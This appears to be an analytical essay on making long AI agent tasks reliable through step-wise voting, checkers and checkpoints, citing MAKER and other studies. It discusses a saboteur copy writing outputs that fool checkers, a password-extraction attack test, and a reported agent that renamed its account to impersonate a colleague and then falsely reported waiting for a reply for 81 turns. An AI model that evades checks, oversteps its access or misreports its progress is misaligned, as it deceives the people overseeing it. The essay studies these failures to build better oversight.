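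Under a constant hazard, dividing a task into short steps does not by itself make success more likely. A model that completes a 27-hour task half the time completes each one-hour piece 97.5% of the time, so it still completes all 27 only half the time. Short steps help because voting on each one is far more effective than voting on the finished work. When each copy fails half the time, a vote among three copies on a finished task with two possible answers gains nothing. If three copies vote on each hour of work instead, a step fails 0.19% of the time and the whole task about 5% of the time.

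That calculation requires a task that divides into steps with comparable answers. METR deliberately avoids tasks that split trivially into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Agents may still have the skills for the individual steps, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that they often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

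### A million steps without an error

MAKER divides a long task into extremely short steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Reasoning models that wrote out the full solution in one go usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

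MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and it returns a move and the resulting position. The system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, then moves to the next step. Each answer is generated without access to the others, so one answer cannot influence the rest.

The success formula is easiest to derive for two competing answers. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1−ε)/ε)^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

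1 / (1 + (ε/(1−ε))^k),

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

(1 + (ε/(1−ε))^k)^(−s).

As k grows, this approaches 1 as long as ε is below 1/2. With more than two answers, the plurality condition applies instead.

The next table applies the formula to a target of 95% success for the whole task.

| Failure probability of one call | Lead needed for 1,000 steps | For a million steps | For a billion steps |
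|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 40% | 25 | 42 | 59 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each extra vote in the lead divides a step's failure probability by about the same factor, and a task a thousand times longer only requires that probability to be a thousand times lower. Total computation is therefore proportional to s ln s. The votes on one step can run in parallel, so the time needed grows only in proportion to s.

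Requiring a lead is also much more efficient than taking a fixed number of votes. Suppose each call fails 0.1% of the time. A majority vote among three copies would finish the 20-disk puzzle without an error only about 4% of the time, while requiring a lead of three votes would raise that to 99.9%. Requiring the lead uses barely more calls, because the first three votes agree on more than 99% of steps and the system collects more only when they don't.

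In terms of the trade-off condition, chaining the steps multiplies the failure probability by about a million, and requiring a lead of three votes divides it by about the same factor, so the whole run is about as reliable as a single call on a single move.

### Why larger steps cost more

If each call had to return m moves at once, two answers would count as the same only if all m moves matched. Long answers rarely match, because each one may contain a different mistake. Meyerson and colleagues assume that all the competing votes go to one wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single move, and treat any other answer as wasted. The expected cost of the whole task is then roughly

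c·s·k / ((1−ε)^(m−1) (1−2ε)),

where c is the cost of producing one move. The term (1−ε)^(m−1) makes the cost grow exponentially with m. If a model fails on 1% of moves, using 10 moves per call raises the cost by about 9%, and using 100 moves makes it 2.7 times as high. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost is more than 10,000 times as high, even though k can be slightly smaller.

This result depends on exact matching. A program that checked the final position after 1,000 moves could reject a bad sequence without needing two good ones to match. Longer calls can also be worthwhile if the model is more accurate when it handles several steps together, an effect the formula doesn't include.

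### The 20-disk run and its clustered errors

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often several models failed on single moves. The rate stayed almost constant as they added disks, and small models did about as well as some more advanced reasoning models. They chose GPT-4.1 mini because it had the lowest projected total cost among the commercial models. With a required lead of three votes, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

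MAKER also discards any response that runs past 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, because both are signs of confusion. In one long response, the model misread the position early and then went in circles until it reached the output limit. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The long responses were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average failure rate.

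Discarding long or badly formatted responses mattered more because it reduced shared failures. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini answered each move twice and never failed both times on the same one. If errors had been independent in the full run, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. This happened much more often when the researchers kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds removed some of the excess.

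Move 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and both sample wrong answers came from reading one of the lists backwards and taking the bottom disk for the top one. They contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the program counted them as different answers and split the wrong vote. Exact matching happened to help here, though it can also split the votes for a right answer.

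A few steps like this could ruin a long run. If a copy fails 40% of the time on one step, a required lead of three still gives the wrong result 23% of the time. Five such steps among a million would give the run a 73% chance of failing. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one on even one step, a larger lead makes failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, so that one awkward phrasing cannot mislead every copy.

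The puzzle was unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied a strategy that left one correct move at each step, and ordinary code counted identical answers. A short prompt held everything a copy needed. Because the researchers knew the right move for every position, they could measure the failure probability before choosing k. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the whole puzzle, but they used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan over many steps rather than find one.

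A preliminary experiment also had the model do part of the planning. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals, much as in Christiano's procedure. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication also has a known method and a single right answer.

### What it costs to vote without a check

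The number of votes per step must increase with the length of the task unless the system learns which steps are correct. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* using a model called the Language Model Agent Machine. It treats the language model as fixed and counts the resources used by the harness, the software that manages memory, tools and repeated calls.

For their proof they used a hidden path through a branching tree. At each of n junctions, the system may sample as many suggestions as it likes, but it cannot go back after choosing a branch. The suggestions look equally reliable on the right path and off it, so an early mistake produces no later warning. As before, γ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If F is the acceptable probability of failure for the whole path, any method needs on average at least

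(n/(4γ²)) ln(n/(8F))

calls. A plurality vote needs the same order of calls when there are only a few possible answers, so no cleverer way of combining the samples can do much better.

Suppose each suggestion is wrong 25% of the time and the system is allowed to fail on 10% of paths. The bound is then 7.1 calls per step for a thousand steps and 14 for a million. MAKER's rule would take about 18 calls per step for a thousand steps, which is within a factor of three of the bound.

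A perfect checker removes the logarithm. The system simply retries each step until the checker accepts an answer, at an average total cost of

n(1+c)/(1−ε),

where c is now the cost of a check relative to a model call. In the same example, a check that costs as much as a call brings the total to 2.7 calls per step, however long the task is. Votes have to make mistakes rare enough that none is likely to occur anywhere on the path. A checker can let them occur and then have the step done again.

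### Checkers that make mistakes

Let a be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and r the chance that it rejects a right one. If an answer has to pass t independent checks, Zhao and colleagues show that the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

(ε/(1−ε)) · (a/(1−r))^t.

Each check helps if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (a < 1−r). The table applies the formula to a model that fails on 5% of steps and a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

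| Checks an answer must pass | Accepted answers that are wrong | Attempts per step | Chance that a 1,000-step task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16% | 1.2 | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 1.3 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.058% | 1.4 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.013% | 1.6 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.0029% | 1.8 | 2.8% |

A mediocre checker is therefore enough for a long task if the system can use it several times on each step. The number of checks must grow with the logarithm of the task's length, as the number of votes does. The number of attempts also grows slowly, because each additional check may reject good work.

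These figures assume that the checks fail independently and that all wrong answers are equally easy to detect. If 20% of wrong answers fool the checker every time, at least 1% of accepted answers will be wrong, no matter how many checks the developer adds. Shared failures limit voting for the same reason. A saboteur could get more wrong answers accepted, since it would look for ones that pass every check.

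### How often to check

Checking every step is wasteful if checks are expensive. A system can instead check every j steps and return to the last approved point, or checkpoint, if it finds an error. With a perfect checker, the expected cost of n steps is

(n/j)(j+c)(1−ε)^(−j).

A longer interval between checks means fewer checks but more lost work after each error. When errors are rare and a check takes much less work than the system does between failures, the best interval is close to √(c/ε) steps, where c is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the chance that a step fails. If a check takes as much work as one step and steps fail 1% of the time, the system should check about every ten steps. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold makes the best interval only ten times longer. If the work of a check grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers, waiting saves no checking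 work, so the system should check every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. Each calculation multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. The model failed on 4.9% of steps. If errors were independent, it should have completed 44.8% of the chains without help, and it completed 51 of 100.

Four steps had been the best interval in a separate calibration. With a check every four steps, only 1 chain in 100 failed, and the process used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls instead of 16. By the earlier formula, a three-copy vote on every step would take 48 calls, and about 11% of chains would still fail.

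The check relied on a shortcut that most tasks lack. Four such calculations in a row are equivalent to one calculation with different constants, and an ordinary program worked out those constants without any extra work by the model. The researchers therefore treat the result as a test of the rule for choosing the interval, given that kind of check. They also found that the failure rate varied sharply between positions in the chain, so, as in the Towers of Hanoi, a single average ε did not describe the model's errors well.

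A second test, closer to ordinary reasoning, used chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem after the first required the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra tried 70 of these chains in several ways, three of which appear in the table.

| Method | Correct final answers | Chains with every problem correct | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
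| One problem at a time, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem at a time, with only the needed answers and a model as checker | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The checker was another model call that accepted or rejected each answer, so this result did not depend on a program that recognised correct work. If the two methods were equally reliable, there would still be a roughly 6% chance of seeing a difference as large as the one between 65 and 70. Working one problem at a time explains little of the improvement, because the version with the full history did only slightly better than a single call.

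The single call also did well, although it had to do all 16 steps at once. Earlier models went wrong unless the steps were tiny, but a stronger model can do more work between checks. The right step size therefore depends on the model, and the smallest useful step for GPT-4.1 mini may be needlessly small for a newer one.

### Regenerating an answer until enough checkers approve

Checkers can also filter answers that have no single correct form. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have one copy of a language model write a response and n other copies judge it independently. If at least h approve, the system releases the response. Otherwise the first copy writes a new one, and the process repeats.

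Let G and B be the chances that a good and a bad response receive at least h approvals. The share of released responses that are bad is

εB / (εB + (1−ε)G),

and the average cost of a released response is

(1+nc) / (εB + (1−ε)G),

measured in units of writing one response, with c as the relative cost of one check.

One test used GPT-4o mini and a question about a quadratic equation. The model nearly always found the right answer at first, but when a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer, it gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers, also copies of GPT-4o mini, saw only the question and the final answer, so they were not exposed to the user's pressure. They approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, the share of wrong answers among 1,000 released responses fell to 15.6%.

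Watts and Sokol report that this test required four approvals, but their predictions and the share of responses the checkers let through both match the formula for three. The next table shows the formula's predictions for different thresholds.

| Approvals required out of six | Wrong answers among those released | Cost relative to one unchecked response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
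| 5 | 0.6% | 15 |
| 6 | 0.08% | 48 |

In the other test, GPT-3.5 acted as a customer-service agent and had to keep a password secret. Without checking, it revealed the password in 11 of 50 responses (22%) to one attack. With checking, 3.2% of 1,000 released responses revealed it. The checkers rejected 137 responses, only one of them wrongly. Both tests used old models and a single prompt each, so they show that the method can work but provide little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

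The simple formula predicted 2.2% for the password test, somewhat below the measured rate. It assumes that all bad responses are equally easy to recognise. In practice some are harder to recognise, and those are the most likely to get through. A second estimate, which gave each sampled response its own approval rate, was 4.2%.

Watts and Sokol also prove that if the output most likely to win a checker's approval is a good one, bad outputs can be made arbitrarily rare, with the failure rate falling exponentially as the cost rises. The developer increases the number of checkers and sets the required share of approvals between the approval rates of the most often approved bad output and the most often approved good one. Good outputs don't have to be more common than bad ones or resemble each other. The method could therefore handle Christiano's example of 99 different good answers and one bad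 one, provided that checkers can tell the bad one apart.

If the condition fails, stricter checking makes the system worse. Suppose checkers approve good outputs 95% of the time, but one output in 10,000 is bad and so persuasive that they approve it 99% of the time. If 200 checkers all have to approve, 28% of released outputs are bad. With 300 checkers, the share is 96%, because the system rejects nearly all the good outputs and keeps trying until it produces a persuasive bad one.

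Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can verify the condition for long texts, because there are far too many possible outputs. They estimate that the two systems could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked response, but they extrapolate from at most 100 sampled responses per task. A persuasive bad output that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would probably not have appeared in such a sample. This may be an acceptable risk for honest errors, but it is the main risk for sabotage, because a failing copy that is trying to get its work released has good reason to write what checkers like best.

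### How close these tasks come to open-ended delegation

In open-ended delegation, a person gives an AI system a goal, and the system has to work out the steps, judge its own progress and deliver one of many acceptable results. The tested tasks had some of these features, but none had all of them.

| Task | Source of the plan | How the system recognised good work |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | A rule in every prompt | Code counted identical answers |
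| Chained arithmetic | A fixed list of operations | A check used constants combined by a program |
| Chained mathematics | A fixed order of problems, but no given solutions | A model accepted or rejected each answer |
| Pressured mathematics and password protection | None needed for a single reply | Several copies of a model voted to approve |

The chained mathematics problems are the long task most like delegated work, because the model had to find its own solutions and another model call checked them. The password test is closest in how replies are judged, since many different replies would have been acceptable. But it required only one reply, and refusing to help was always safe. A system that refuses whenever its checkers are strict would be reliable but of little use for such work.

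Commercial descriptions of voting systems often depend on similar restrictions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that builds AI agents, proposes splitting office tasks into small actions and having several models vote on each. To be suitable, an action must have a single correct output that someone can check objectively. The reliability calculation also assumes that copies fail independently and less than half the time.

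Returning to a checkpoint is harder when the work has no fixed plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to prevent the failure in only 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

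Some actions also have effects outside the agent's records. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back or unsent the message. Other agents have repeated payments they had already made after a restart.

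Model checkers may also be weakest on tasks that a program can't check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results suggest that the favourable values of a and r found in mathematics may not carry over to such tasks, although they don't measure how often a checker accepts bad work.

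The same gap appears in task lengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks. The factor is uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a different index of model ability. If it is even roughly right, steps in real work would have to be much shorter than METR's figures suggest to reach the same reliability.

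Still, a useful checker may not need exceptional judgement. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A separate copy assigned to look for such evidence could have caught many of these errors in time to change the plan. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the AI reader knew that every run had failed, while a checker at work would also have to avoid false alarms about runs that were going well.
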